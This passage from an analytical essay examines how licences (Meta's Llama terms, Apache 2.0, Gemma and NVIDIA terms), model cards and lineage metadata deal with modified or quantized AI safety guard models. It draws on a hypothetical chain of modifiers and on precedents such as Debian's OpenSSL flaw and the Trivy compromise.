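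Some modifiers may have no licence at all. The policy denies people domiciled in the European Union, and companies based there, the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as "natively multimodal", so the exclusion appears to apply to it. If B were a student in Lyon, B would have had no right to convert the file or publish the result. If D were in the Union, D could still buy the service from C as long as C was based outside it, because Meta lets companies outside the Union sell products containing these models to European customers.

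Under section 3 of the licence, Meta supplies the model "as is" and the licensee is "solely responsible" for judging whether to use or redistribute it. Section 4 rules out claims against Meta for lost profits and for indirect, consequential or punitive damages. It doesn't mention direct damages, the loss that follows immediately from a fault, but a licensee seeking those would still have to overcome the disclaimer in section 3.

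Section 5(b) gives modifiers ownership of their own changes, as between them and Meta. This is ownership of intellectual property, so it determines who may license or sell the changes but doesn't by itself make the owner liable for harm. Because B owns its changes, though, it would be awkward for B to present its file as simply the original developer's guard. The ownership also has limited value, because if Meta ends the licence after a breach, the modifier must delete Meta's materials, and the changes are useless without the original guard.

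Section 5(c) contains an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's losses. The licensee must protect Meta against any third party's claim "arising out of or related to" the licensee's use or distribution of the model. The clause has no upper limit and no exception for faults in Meta's own work. Even if the original guard would also have missed the injured user's message, the wording would let the original developer recover its losses from B or C, although neither of them caused the miss. A court might well refuse to read the clause that broadly.

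The drafting also leaves a gap, because section 6 doesn't list section 5 among the sections that survive the end of the licence. A modifier whose licence Meta had terminated could argue that it owed nothing for claims that arrived afterwards. Meta could reply that the promise covers everything the modifier distributed while the licence was running. Meta therefore has a reason to hesitate before terminating a careless modifier's licence, because that might weaken its claim to reimbursement.

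### Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004) is about twenty years older than the guards it now covers, and it uses the vocabulary of program code. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) places the guard under this licence and a separate usage policy. The policy adds almost nothing, since OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY*, in the version published with the general model gpt-oss-20b, is two sentences long and requires only compliance with applicable law.

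Section 4 requires anyone who distributes copies to include the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices that still apply, and reproduce the attributions in any NOTICE file. Modified files must "carry prominent notices stating that You changed the files". A line reading "B changed this file" would be enough. Even from this short line, C and D would have known that A's test results described a different file and that they could ask B about the difference.

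The rule is harder to apply to a model than to a program. A programmer can put the notice in a comment at the top of a source file. A weights file is a long list of numbers, so B would have to put the notice in the file's metadata or an accompanying document, and someone whose software downloads the model automatically may never open either. B might also argue that it hadn't modified anything. The licence distinguishes the source form of a work from its "object" form, which includes whatever results from a mechanical transformation of the source, and a 4-bit conversion is fairly mechanical. The argument seems weak to the extent that rounding changes the numbers and can change verdicts, but the licence doesn't settle the question.

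The licence leaves a bigger gap for hosts, because the duties in section 4 apply to people who distribute copies, and C sends out only verdicts. Under Apache 2.0, C doesn't have to tell D which file it runs, that B changed the file, or even that A made the original. The notice rule doesn't cover the template either, if C keeps it on its own server. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the guard's model card, warns that the model won't work correctly outside the "harmony" format, OpenAI's standard layout for a conversation. A host that used another layout wouldn't breach the Apache licence, but it would have ignored a written warning, which could count against it if somebody sued it for carelessness.

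Section 7 disclaims warranties in much the same words as Meta's section 3. Section 8 is broader than Meta's limit on liability because it also rules out direct damages, and it protects both the licensor and everyone whose work the licensor has incorporated. Both sections make an exception for what the law requires, and section 8 gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example.

Modifiers may choose their own terms for their changes. If B chose Apache 2.0 again, C would accept the risk of A's work under A's licence and the risk of B's work under B's. If C then put a similar disclaimer in its contract with D, nobody in the chain would have promised that the guard worked.

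Section 9, however, lets someone who redistributes the work offer a warranty, support or an indemnity, and charge for it. The redistributor must make the promise only on its own behalf and must cover any liability that other contributors incur because of it. For example, a company that supplied D with a copy of the guard could guarantee a recall of at least 80 percent on an agreed set of messages. If the guard fell short and D made a claim against A over that guarantee, the company would have to protect A. But if nobody makes such a promise, A gets no indemnity. In that respect, Apache 2.0 protects an original developer less than Meta's licence does.

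### Google's change of licence and NVIDIA's guardrail clause

Google released earlier Gemma models under its own Gemma Terms of Use. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the Gemma 4 models, released in April 2026, were the first in the family under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google's ShieldGemma guards came earlier. According to Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, ShieldGemma 2 is an image guard built on Gemma 3, and users must accept Google's own licence. Anyone who modifies it is therefore still bound by the older terms, despite the change for Gemma 4. The same should hold for the first ShieldGemma, which dates from 2024.

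The older terms require people who redistribute a model to pass on Google's restrictions on use and to mark modified files with prominent notices. The first requirement is meant to bind even people who never visit Google's website, so if B gives C a ShieldGemma derivative, B should pass on the restrictions too. Apache 2.0, the new licence, still requires notices on modified files but doesn't list forbidden uses. Google says it spares developers "prescriptive terms of service".

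These terms can accumulate as a model passes from one developer to another. *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* describes a guard that NVIDIA made by fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3. NVIDIA trained a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and merged them into the model. Users must comply with an open licence called OpenMDW as well as Google's terms and prohibited-use policy. Anyone who compresses and republishes this guard must account for both companies' work.

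NVIDIA goes further than Meta or Google in regulating weakened safeguards. Its Open Model License Agreement automatically ends users' rights if they reduce the efficacy of a "safety guardrail" in a model without a substantially similar one appropriate to their use. NVIDIA probably had chatbots in mind. If the clause also applies when the model is itself a guard, a bad conversion could end B's licence without B noticing. A small loss of recall, like the 0.8 points that Red Hat AI measured, might be harmless because the compressed guard could count as substantially similar. The clause doesn't specify how much loss is too much, and a modifier who never tests can't know whether their guard still qualifies.

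A host can add conditions of this kind to a guard model that someone else developed. NVIDIA offers Llama Guard 4 as a trial service, displays "Built with Llama", and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. It also applies its own Community Model License on top of Meta's licence. NVIDIA's licence forbids misrepresenting who made a model and making its guardrails less effective. Customers therefore accept a restriction on weakening safeguards that Meta's terms do not contain in the same form.

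Developers seem to be moving towards simpler licences. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a general model, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026. In April, NVIDIA (2026) introduced an agreement that allows commercial use and derivatives on permissive terms. If Meta's future guards follow Muse Glimmer, more modifiers will have to mark their changes and fewer will have to indemnify the original developer. Modifiers need to read the terms to know they must mark changes, and even an original developer can leave the terms out. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out that one of Google's Gemma 4 repositories had the Apache label but no copy of the licence.

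### What to call a derivative

Meta and Google have nearly opposite rules about names. Meta's licence requires the name of a distributed model to begin with "Llama" if its maker used Meta's materials, or their outputs, to create, train or improve it. In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks modifiers not to use "gemma" in a model's name, though they may put it after the name in the repository path or mention it in the description. Google wants to prevent confusion about whether a model comes from its own team.

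Suppose B fine-tunes a guard for medical chats. Under Meta's rule, B might call it "Llama Guard Medical", and many readers would assume that Meta had made and tested it. Under Google's approach, B might call it "MedScreen". Readers would then know to send complaints to B, but might not know that the guard is built on Google's work. If Google announced a defect in ShieldGemma and D searched its list of suppliers for "Gemma", D would miss MedScreen. Meta's rule therefore makes it easier to trace a known defect, while Google's approach helps people find the party who can explain a change.

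A single name can serve both purposes. Google's example has the form "companyname/modelname-gemma-4-31b", which identifies the modifier, the derivative and the original. Readers may mistake the whole string for the model's name, which would blur Google's distinction between a name and a path, but they would probably be better informed than under either rule alone.

Meta's naming rule also covers models that contain none of its weights. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences did not allow developers to train other models on Llama outputs. Later licences, including the *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* that applies to Llama Guard 3-8B, allow it if the new model's name starts with "Llama". A developer could therefore use Llama Guard 3-8B to label messages, then train a small classifier of a different design on those labels. The classifier's name would have to start with "Llama", even though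 Meta did not help build it and running Meta's guard would reveal little about the classifier's faults.

It is less clear whether the rule covers a plain conversion. Meta's examples concern training, and B trained nothing, although B did arguably use Meta's materials to "create" a model. Modifiers who only convert a file often have a practical reason to keep the old name, because people search for it. For example, the Hugging Face user tengsnake named a derivative *Llama-Guard-4-12B-NVFP4*, which is the full name of Meta's guard followed by the name of a 4-bit number format. A specialist will recognize the ending as a sign of compression, but a newcomer could mistake the file for an official version, because only the account name in front shows that it came from somebody else.

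The trademark terms in Apache 2.0 allow a modifier to use the licensor's names only for customary purposes, such as describing where the work came from. B may therefore write "converted from A's guard", but the licence gives B no right to imply that A endorsed the conversion. B may have implied this by copying A's model card unchanged.

### Whom the licences bind

The injured user accepted none of these terms. Meta's licence binds people who click "I Accept" or who use or distribute any part of the model. A might argue that typing into D's chatbot counts as use, but the argument would be weak because the user didn't know the guard existed. A disclaimer in A's licence can therefore limit what B or C may claim from A, but it doesn't stop the user from suing A.

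A disclaimer can also fail between the parties. Meta's section 3 and both of Apache's protective sections apply unless applicable law requires otherwise. Meta's section 4 doesn't include that exception, but a contract can't override mandatory law, such as the European rule that stops makers of defective products from contracting out of liability to injured people.

Suppose the user sued A and won $500,000. If A had published its guard under Meta's terms, it could demand the money from B and C, since the claim relates to B's distribution of the guard and C's use of it. The licence has no rule for dividing the sum between them, so A would probably pursue whichever could pay. If A had used Apache 2.0, it would have no such contractual right and could recover only what the general law allows one defendant to recover from another.

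B's position before the accident also depends on the licence. Under Meta's terms, B could comply with the licence by attaching it and the required notices, even without disclosing the conversion. Under Apache 2.0 or the older Gemma terms, B would breach the licence by failing to mark the file as modified. A could then object that B had no permission to distribute it, which might get B's page taken down, but C would still have its copy. Under Meta's terms, C has its own licence, which began when C accepted the terms or gained access to the model, so ending B's licence wouldn't automatically end C's.

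A would first have to find out. Meta gives an email address for reporting unlicensed uses and violations of its policy, but it can't see the inputs or outputs of a model once somebody has downloaded it.

Meta's terms would require C to give D a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". D might have the same obligations to its own users if a chat service that sends messages to C's server "contains" the guard, which is debatable. None of this would reveal B's conversion or C's template. D could get that information if its contract required C to name the exact file and template, report their recall when used together, and give warning before changing either. C might charge more for such a contract or refuse to sign it, though a refusal would at least give D a reason to run its own tests of the service.

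## What model cards record about a modified guard

Most people who download a guard will see no description of it except the model card. In the invented case, B left A's card in place after converting the file, so C and D read a description of a guard they weren't running. Some public pages for real guards have similar gaps. About 70 percent of the models on Hugging Face lack the tag that links a modified model to the one it was made from.

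### Where a derivative's card comes from

On Hugging Face, the card is a text file called README.md, which the site displays as the model's page (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). A header holds short entries that software can read, such as the licence and the parent model, and the rest is prose. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face adopted them after members of that group moved there. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sections on bias, risks and limitations remain optional and often lack detail.

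Someone who modifies a guard model can write a new model card, copy the old one or publish the model without any. Copying takes the least effort and can be unintentional, because the card is included when someone downloads the original model's whole folder, converts the weights and uploads the result.

Missing cards are common too. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face have no card and fewer than 15 percent have a reported accuracy. Popular models usually have cards. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them, 376 with fields specific to safety. Much of that safety text is too vague to use, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" with no account of what was tested. Among the 500, the amount of documentation depended on the developer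 and was almost unrelated to download count. C therefore can't assume that a guard with many downloads is properly documented.

### Copied test scores

Suppose A's card reports a recall of 85 percent, and B rounds the weights and copies the card. The figure on B's page looks like a measurement, but it is a guess, because nobody has measured the new file. It may be a good guess, since Red Hat AI's careful compression of Llama Guard 4 lowered recall by only 0.8 points. But a reader of the copied card cannot tell whether B's conversion lowered recall by that little or by 15 points.

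B could have detected a large loss of recall with a small test. If recall were still 85 percent, the guard should flag about 170 of 200 harmful messages, with a standard deviation of about 5. A result of 140 would be six standard deviations too low. B would also have to run A's original file on the same messages, in case they were harder than A's test messages, but that would take only an evening for someone who already has both files.

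*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found only a weak positive correlation between the completeness of a model's card and the model's measured performance, so a fuller card doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

### What some real pages disclose

Red Hat AI's card for its compressed Llama Guard 4 names the compression method and lists scores for both the original and compressed versions. It is a good example of what a modifier can document, though other pages include much less.

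The Hugging Face account scikit-plots offers a copy of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two guards, and uses OpenAI's text as the model card. The card still refers to "our harmony response format" and includes OpenAI's commitment to take in user feedback, but it gives no contact for the account's owner. It mentions no change to the model. The files may be identical to OpenAI's, in which case the description is accurate, but the page would look the same if scikit-plots had retrained the guard and kept the card. The card contains no test scores that could have become outdated, and with 15 downloads in a month, the copy can't have reached many people.

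The *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page in Microsoft Foundry's model catalogue names OpenAI as the publisher and labels the model "Version 2", but does not explain how it differs from version 1 or give any test results. The "Key use cases" and "Out of scope use cases" fields both read "The provider has not supplied this information." However, the description higher up includes OpenAI's statement that the guard is for safety work and that people should use the general gpt-oss models for anything else. A customer whose software reads only the labelled fields would miss that statement. A customer who got odd verdicts would also have to guess whether to write to OpenAI or Microsoft.

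Modular, a company that makes software for running models, had even less on its page for a quantized Llama Guard 3 in February 2025. The only text was Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, with no information about who had quantized the guard, how they had done it, or whether anyone had tested the result.

These few pages can't show how common each practice is, but two of the three belong to established companies.

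### The base_model tag

A modifier can name the parent model in the base_model entry of the card's header. Hugging Face uses this entry to draw a "model tree" on the page. Researchers join these links into a much larger family tree, with an arrow from each model to its parent, or to each of its parents if it was made by merging several models. Because the entries have many gaps, *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several kinds of metadata, in stages, to recover links that any single field would have missed.

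The tag can also be wrong when it is present. The tree for scikit-plots' copy lists its parent as gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's general model, instead of OpenAI's guard. The copy therefore appears as a sibling of the guard, and anyone looking for derivatives under the guard would miss it. OpenAI correctly lists the general gpt-oss-120b as the parent of its own larger guard, which it made from that model. Scikit-plots probably copied the header along with the rest of the card.

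A search of the cards' prose might find it, because a copied card names the original throughout. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how well a model's parent can be identified from the prose after somebody has removed the header. Each method ranked a list of candidates, and a score of 1 meant the right parent always came first. A method that used only the structure of the family tree scored 0.549. Moving the models named in the card's text to the top of the list raised the score to 0.831. About 94 percent of the test cases were fine-tuned models, though, so the result may not hold for quantized ones.

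### How often the records survive

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of base_model tags. Of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, 568,496 (29.6 percent) had one. The total includes original models, which have no parent to name, so the share among derivatives must be higher, though nobody knows by how much. At least half of all derivatives could have the tag only if originals made up at least 41 percent of the models on the site, which seems unlikely given how many people convert and retrain existing models.

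Jewitt and colleagues mainly studied whether licence documents are kept as models pass from one party to the next. They selected models with at least one "like", added those models' ancestors, and dropped any model without a declared training dataset somewhere in its ancestry. They then searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for Python programs that load these models, and kept those with at least one star. This left 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. The main audit used only chains in which the dataset, model and application each had one of three permissive licence labels (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause).

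Of the 4,077 models in those chains, 95.8 percent did not include the full text of the licence named on their label. Only 132 had both the text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing", because the models are labelled as free to reuse but lack the documents that grant that freedom. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, only seven had both documents.

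They then looked at models that did have both and checked whether the copyright notice reappeared in applications. It did for 121 of 2,104 model-application pairs, or 5.75 percent. An application that uses two such models counts twice.

This last figure probably overstates how often developers fail to comply with licences. The search found code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the model when it runs instead of including a copy. The Apache licence requires people to preserve notices only when they distribute copies, so many of the missing notices may not break any licence. The matching was also literal, so a reworded notice counted as missing. The 95.8 percent figure is more reliable, because the method for finding licence files found at least some of the licences in 98 percent of the model repositories that Jewitt and colleagues checked in full, so overlooked files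 can't explain much of the gap.

The sample probably excluded guard conversions like B's, which had no likes and no known users on GitHub. The audit also didn't check for statements that somebody had changed a file, which is the notice C and D needed. But if developers seldom include even the standard text of a licence, which takes a minute to copy, they probably don't reliably describe their changes either.

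### Working out the lineage afterwards

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models that were on Hugging Face in January 2025. They found no stated method of reuse, such as fine-tuning or quantization, for 52.7 percent, and no licence for about 60 percent. They tried to fill these gaps using config.json, a small settings file that the usual software needs to load a model.

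Ajibode and colleagues read a model's parent from its files rather than predicting it. The settings file often records where the modifier loaded the earlier model from. If it doesn't, they look for base_model in the card's header. For 93 percent of the models, at least one of these places had an entry, but many entries were useless. One 4-bit model, for example, gives its parent as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x", a temporary folder on somebody's computer. Ajibode and colleagues could confirm about 151,000 links between a parent and a child.

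A classifier then predicts how the child model was made from the names of the entries in its settings file and the tags on its page. An entry such as "quantization_config.bits" suggests compression. On 16,579 models held back from training, the classifier predicted the method correctly 83.2 percent of the time and the licence 74.2 percent. An older approach, which takes a vote among other models made from the same parent, got the method right 68 percent of the time in the cases where it could make a prediction.

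These scores should be discounted somewhat. About 68 percent of the models with a known method were fine-tuned, so answering "fine-tuned" every time might do nearly as well as the older approach. The "correct" answers came from keywords such as "4bit" in settings files, tags and model names, so the test measures agreement with those keywords, not with what modifiers say they did. Models without such keywords most need a prediction, and their methods may well be harder to predict. For a warning about a dangerous guard, a wrong guess about the method would matter less than a missing parent model, which the classifier can't identify.

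If B's conversion software recorded the number format in the settings file, C could have simply opened the file and seen that the guard was in a 4-bit format, although the model card described a 16-bit guard.

A model's weights can help identify its parent even if the tag is lost. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples from fixed positions in a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known models. It needs 100 to 300 megabytes and about two minutes for a model of 7 billion weights. Rounding the weights leaves most of their pattern intact. A 4-bit copy of the general model Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 real models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 that had one and made no false match in 107 difficult comparisons.

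The test found no errors in 107 tries, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 percent, which would produce many false accusations across Hugging Face's 2.9 million repositories. Guards are also harder to trace because many are fine-tuned from general models and remain very close to them. Llama Guard 3 comes from Llama 3.1, so the tool might trace a copy of the guard only as far as the general model. A could add its own guard to the comparison set, though the tool reports a tie when two related candidates fit almost equally well. The tool also can't recognize a new model trained only on the guard's outputs. Still, a hosting site could run a check like this on every upload and ask the uploader to confirm the likely parent.

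### Warning the people who use a derivative

Suppose A discovers that its guard misses a common way of asking about overdoses. A's main public way to reach people who use derivatives is the model tree, where it can look up the modifiers and leave a message on each one's page. But B copied A's card, including its header, so B's file may not be listed under A's guard. The file's page shows how many people downloaded it but not who they were, so A can't write to C directly.

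Even a message that reaches the right page may go unread. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined complaints and questions about licences. On GitHub, 61 percent were closed within a day, but on Hugging Face's model pages half remained unresolved after two years. When Wang and colleagues reported 60 licence conflicts, developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight by the time of writing. People may respond faster to a safety warning than to a licence complaint. But if 40 of a guard's 100 derivatives had correct tags and a fifth of those modifiers acted on the warning, only eight pages would change, and the hosts who had already downloaded the other 92 would not be told.

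A might do better to start with the biggest republishers. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found a growing group of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. lmstudio-community, an account that republishes models in compressed formats, received 16.4 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek, the most-downloaded original developer. One message to an account of that size could protect more users than hundreds of messages to people like B. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record where the most popular models came from, because Hugging Face's metadata often omitted this.

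### What repositories do and don't check

A can also complain to the repository. Hugging Face lets users report a model and can restrict or remove it. Chae and colleagues want repositories to remove, delist or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, but B's conversion might not qualify because it is careless rather than abusive.

Removing B's page would stop new downloads, but it could make things worse for C, which already has a copy, because the page may be the only public place where C would see a warning. The repository would do better to block the download and leave the page up with a notice of the fault.

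Hugging Face does little to prevent the problem. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the base_model field as optional and unverified, and note that the company once asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand. Jewitt and colleagues report that Hugging Face has a policy on licence files but does not enforce it. Neither account suggests that anyone checks whether the scores on a model card were measured on the model file it accompanies.

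When anyone does check, it is therefore usually an outsider. In July 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei had derived one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. One statistical pattern in the weights had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the repository that hosted it, and no neutral party could repeat the work. A dispute over a little-known guard model would attract far less attention.

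### A card for a modified guard

A useful card for B's file could be very short. It would need six entries:

| Entry | What B would write | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Parent file | The name, version and hash of A's file | C can match a fault that A announces to B's file |
| Exact change | "16 to 4 bits", with the software, its version and its settings | C can judge the risk and try to repeat the conversion |
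| Tests rerun | Recall and false-alarm rate of both files on the same messages, or "none" | D knows whether the scores describe this guard |
| Prompt template | The full text B used in the tests | C can see that its own template differs |
| Contact | An address that B reads | A and C can report a fault |
| Expiry | A date after which users should look for a newer card | C has a reason to come back |

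A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. It identifies A's exact release, while a name like "Llama Guard" could refer to any of several releases. The hash doesn't prove that B started from that file.

The first three entries follow published proposals. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that discloses which earlier models shaped a new one and what testers observed under realistic misuse, including known failures. They also suggest that developers sign cards cryptographically and that repositories automatically pass information about a model's origins on to its derivatives. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standards for listing software components, now have AI versions that include a model's parents, though Ajibode and colleagues point out that the information needed to fill them in often doesn't exist.

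The template entry matters because hosts may start from the ready-made sample code that Hugging Face adds to model pages. On the pages for OpenAI's larger guard and scikit-plots' copy, some of that code sends the guard the question "What is the capital of France?" and supplies no policy. A host who started from that sample would have to find out elsewhere how to use the model as a guard.

Adding entries to the model card could just leave more of them blank. Chae and colleagues accept that long mandatory disclosures often fail to inform anyone, though they expect developers to cope with them better than consumers do. Conversion software could fill in the parent model and the change automatically, since it has access to the original file and its own settings. B would then have to supply a contact and a date, paste in the template, and either run the tests or write "none".

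The expiry date is there because A can't contact C. If B's card expired after six months, C would have to return to the page to check whether the guard was still fit to use, and might find A's warning there. An abandoned derivative would also be easy to recognize, because nobody would have renewed its card.

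## Precedents from modified security software

Programmers have modified and repackaged other people's security software for decades, and some of their mistakes resemble B's. The closest precedent is from 2006, when developers of the free operating system Debian changed the encryption library OpenSSL and left users with guessable keys for almost two years. In the March 2026 break-in at Trivy, a security scanner, attackers instead put harmful code into the official releases.

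| | Debian's OpenSSL | Trivy and LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Debian's copy lost a line that fed randomness into the key generator | Official releases gained code that stole passwords and keys |
| Who changed it? | A Debian maintainer, by mistake | Attackers with stolen credentials |
| How did it come to light? | A developer noticed repeated numbers after about 20 months | Trivy's team spotted the first wave within about three hours |
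| Who repaired it? | Debian | Trivy's and LiteLLM's teams, each for its own releases |
| Who bore the cost? | Users and administrators who had to replace keys | Users who had to replace stolen credentials |
| What rule followed? | Recommended labels for every patch | Advice to accept only exact, known files |

### How Debian broke OpenSSL

Debian is a distribution whose volunteers collect programs written elsewhere, adapt them to work together and publish the results, usually under the original names. A Debian maintainer is therefore a modifier, much like B. OpenSSL creates keys, the secret numbers that protect remote logins and encrypted connections.

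OpenSSL kept a pool of unpredictable data so that nobody could guess the keys it generated. One function mixed the contents of a block of memory, typically random data from the operating system, into the pool. Another function drew random bytes from the pool when a program requested them. It first mixed in whatever was left in the memory that the program had set aside to receive those bytes. OpenSSL's developers reasoned that this leftover data could do no harm and might add a little unpredictability.

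Reading memory before storing anything in it is usually a mistake. Valgrind, a tool that looks for such mistakes, produced many warnings about OpenSSL. They led to two identical lines of code, in two functions that used OpenSSL's pool of random data. In the function that drew from the pool, the line only added whatever the memory already held, so deleting it did almost no harm. In the other function, the line put data into the pool, so deleting it kept out the operating system's random data. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008), that function still raised its estimate of how much randomness the pool held, so OpenSSL's own check for a shortage didn't catch the problem.

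The only unpredictable input left was the process ID, the number Linux gives each running program. It had 32,767 possible values, so an affected machine could make only that many different login keys of any given type and length. Within two days of Debian's announcement, the security project Metasploit had published complete sets of the possible keys for two common types.

The bug lasted so long because the output of any single program still looked random. The repetition showed only when someone compared the output of many separate runs, and Cox couldn't think of a plausible test that would have caught it. A chat log that a reader posted under Cox's article suggests that Luciano Bello found the bug by accident, when he needed a lot of prime numbers and sometimes got the same ones again.

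### What the maintainer asked

Debian's bug report *valgrind-clean the RNG* (19 April 2006) prompted the change. On 1 May, the package's maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, wrote to openssl-dev, a public mailing list. He quoted the two lines without naming the functions they came from and suggested disabling both. He admitted he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the random number generator, and asked what people thought.

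About three hours later, Ulf Möller replied from an OpenSSL address: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." The next morning, another subscriber reported that OpenSSL already had a build option, PURIFY, that stopped the warnings. It switched off only the harmless line and would have left the pool working, but Roeckx disabled both lines. Cox was surprised that Debian never tried to get the finished patch into OpenSSL.

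When Debian announced the flaw two years later, Ben Laurie of the OpenSSL team blamed Debian. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008) argued that distributors should send their changes to the original project instead of patching their own copies, and that nobody should fix a bug they don't understand. He wrote that if Debian had sent in its patch, the team would have "fallen about laughing" and then explained why it was a terrible idea.

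But Debian had asked OpenSSL's developers on the openssl-dev mailing list. Klimov (2008), in *Re: The perils of security tools*, reproduced Roeckx's question and guessed that nobody at OpenSSL had bothered to check which code he meant. Laurie said openssl-dev was the wrong place to ask. Edge (2008), in *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation*, pointed out that OpenSSL's website described the list as a place for discussing the library's development, and that the address Laurie preferred didn't appear in the project's documentation.

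People also disagreed about what Möller had agreed to. Cox first summarized the replies as permission to go ahead. A reader, Jake Nelson, objected that a change which "helps with debugging" is very different from one fit for release. Cox conceded that he hadn't noticed this reading, and that the whole exchange could have been about temporary changes.

Debian's share of the fault still looks larger. Only Debian knew it would ship the change to everyone who used its system, and its maintainer had written that he didn't know what the change would do. One sentence from a stranger about debugging was weak justification for shipping it. OpenSSL contributed by relying on a trick it had barely documented and by answering a question about security code too casually. Edge thinks it very unlikely that OpenSSL would have accepted a formal submission of the patch, and Cox thinks that showing an OpenSSL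 developer the file before and after the change would probably have exposed the mistake.

Roeckx did more than B, who converted A's guard without asking anyone. But asking might not have helped B much. If one of A's engineers had replied that 4 bits "should be fine", A and B would later have had the same argument about what the engineer meant. The answer would have been worth relying on only if the engineer had tested B's converted file.

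### The clean-up

Debian took responsibility for repairing its modified openssl package. In the advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), Debian's security team attributed the flaw to "an incorrect Debian-specific change" and told users to install a corrected package, then recreate every affected key.

Correcting the package was easy, but replacing the keys took far more work, and much of it fell to people who had never run Debian's version of OpenSSL. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, explains that a user could create a key on a Debian machine and register it on a server that ran a different system. Anyone with the list of possible keys could then log in to that server as the user. Debian stopped accepting key-based logins on its own machines and reset all their passwords, and Edge suggested that other administrators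 might need to delete every registered key.

The dates were also less certain than the advisory implied. Weimer named 0.9.8c-1, which Debian uploaded in September 2006, as the first vulnerable version. But Debian's bug tracker had recorded the Valgrind problem as fixed in version 0.9.8b-1, in May. If that version already contained the harmful change, some people who made keys over the summer may have wrongly believed their keys were safe.

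Some weak keys were still in use many years after the faulty package was gone. Hanno Böck's *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) reports that many e-mail systems were still signing messages with them. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) gives the number as at least 855, about a quarter of a percent of the domains Böck checked.

A bad guard's mistakes could also persist after the guard is gone. If a developer used B's file to label messages and then trained a new classifier on those labels, the classifier would learn some of the guard's mistakes and keep them even after B deleted the file. The developer would have to relabel the messages and train again, just as Debian's users had to make new keys.

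Debian's developers then discussed how to keep track of their own changes. *Debian contemplates patch management* (Corbet, 2008) reports that Debian often combined all of its changes to a program into a single file without explanations, so outsiders struggled to review them. Joey Hess proposed treating every difference from the original program as a bug, because Debian's developers already accepted responsibility for bugs. Others thought this would create pointless paperwork.

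Raphaël Hertzog, who had started the discussion, later drafted the milder *Patch Tagging Guidelines* (2009). He asks maintainers to give each patch a description and an author or origin. Optional entries record who reviewed the patch and whether the maintainer has sent it to the original project. The guidelines distinguish a patch that nobody has sent yet from one that only makes sense inside Debian. Debian recommends these labels but doesn't require them. Debian's *Lintian tag* describes an automatic check that flags unsent patches. Debian's *Refresh of the Patch Tagging Guidelines* (2026) proposes standard steps that software can follow to determine a patch's status.

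The labels might not have stopped the OpenSSL mistake. Roeckx could have honestly filled in the entry about contacting the original project with a link to his mailing-list question. The reviewer entry would have been more revealing, because nobody had reviewed the patch. A model card could also include a reviewer entry. B would have had to leave it blank, and C might have asked why.

### When the official release is the problem

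Aqua Security's Trivy checks software for known security holes, and companies often run it automatically each time they build a new version of their product. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a configuration mistake in late February 2026 and stole a privileged credential. Trivy's team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used the remaining access to publish an altered release and to redirect almost all the version labels of a companion tool to altered code.

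The altered code stole passwords and keys from the machines it ran on. The normal scan also ran, so users saw the results they expected. Trivy's team removed the bad files after about three hours, but the attackers returned on 22 March and posted more. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had downloaded certain Trivy versions from Docker's repository between 19 and 23 March.

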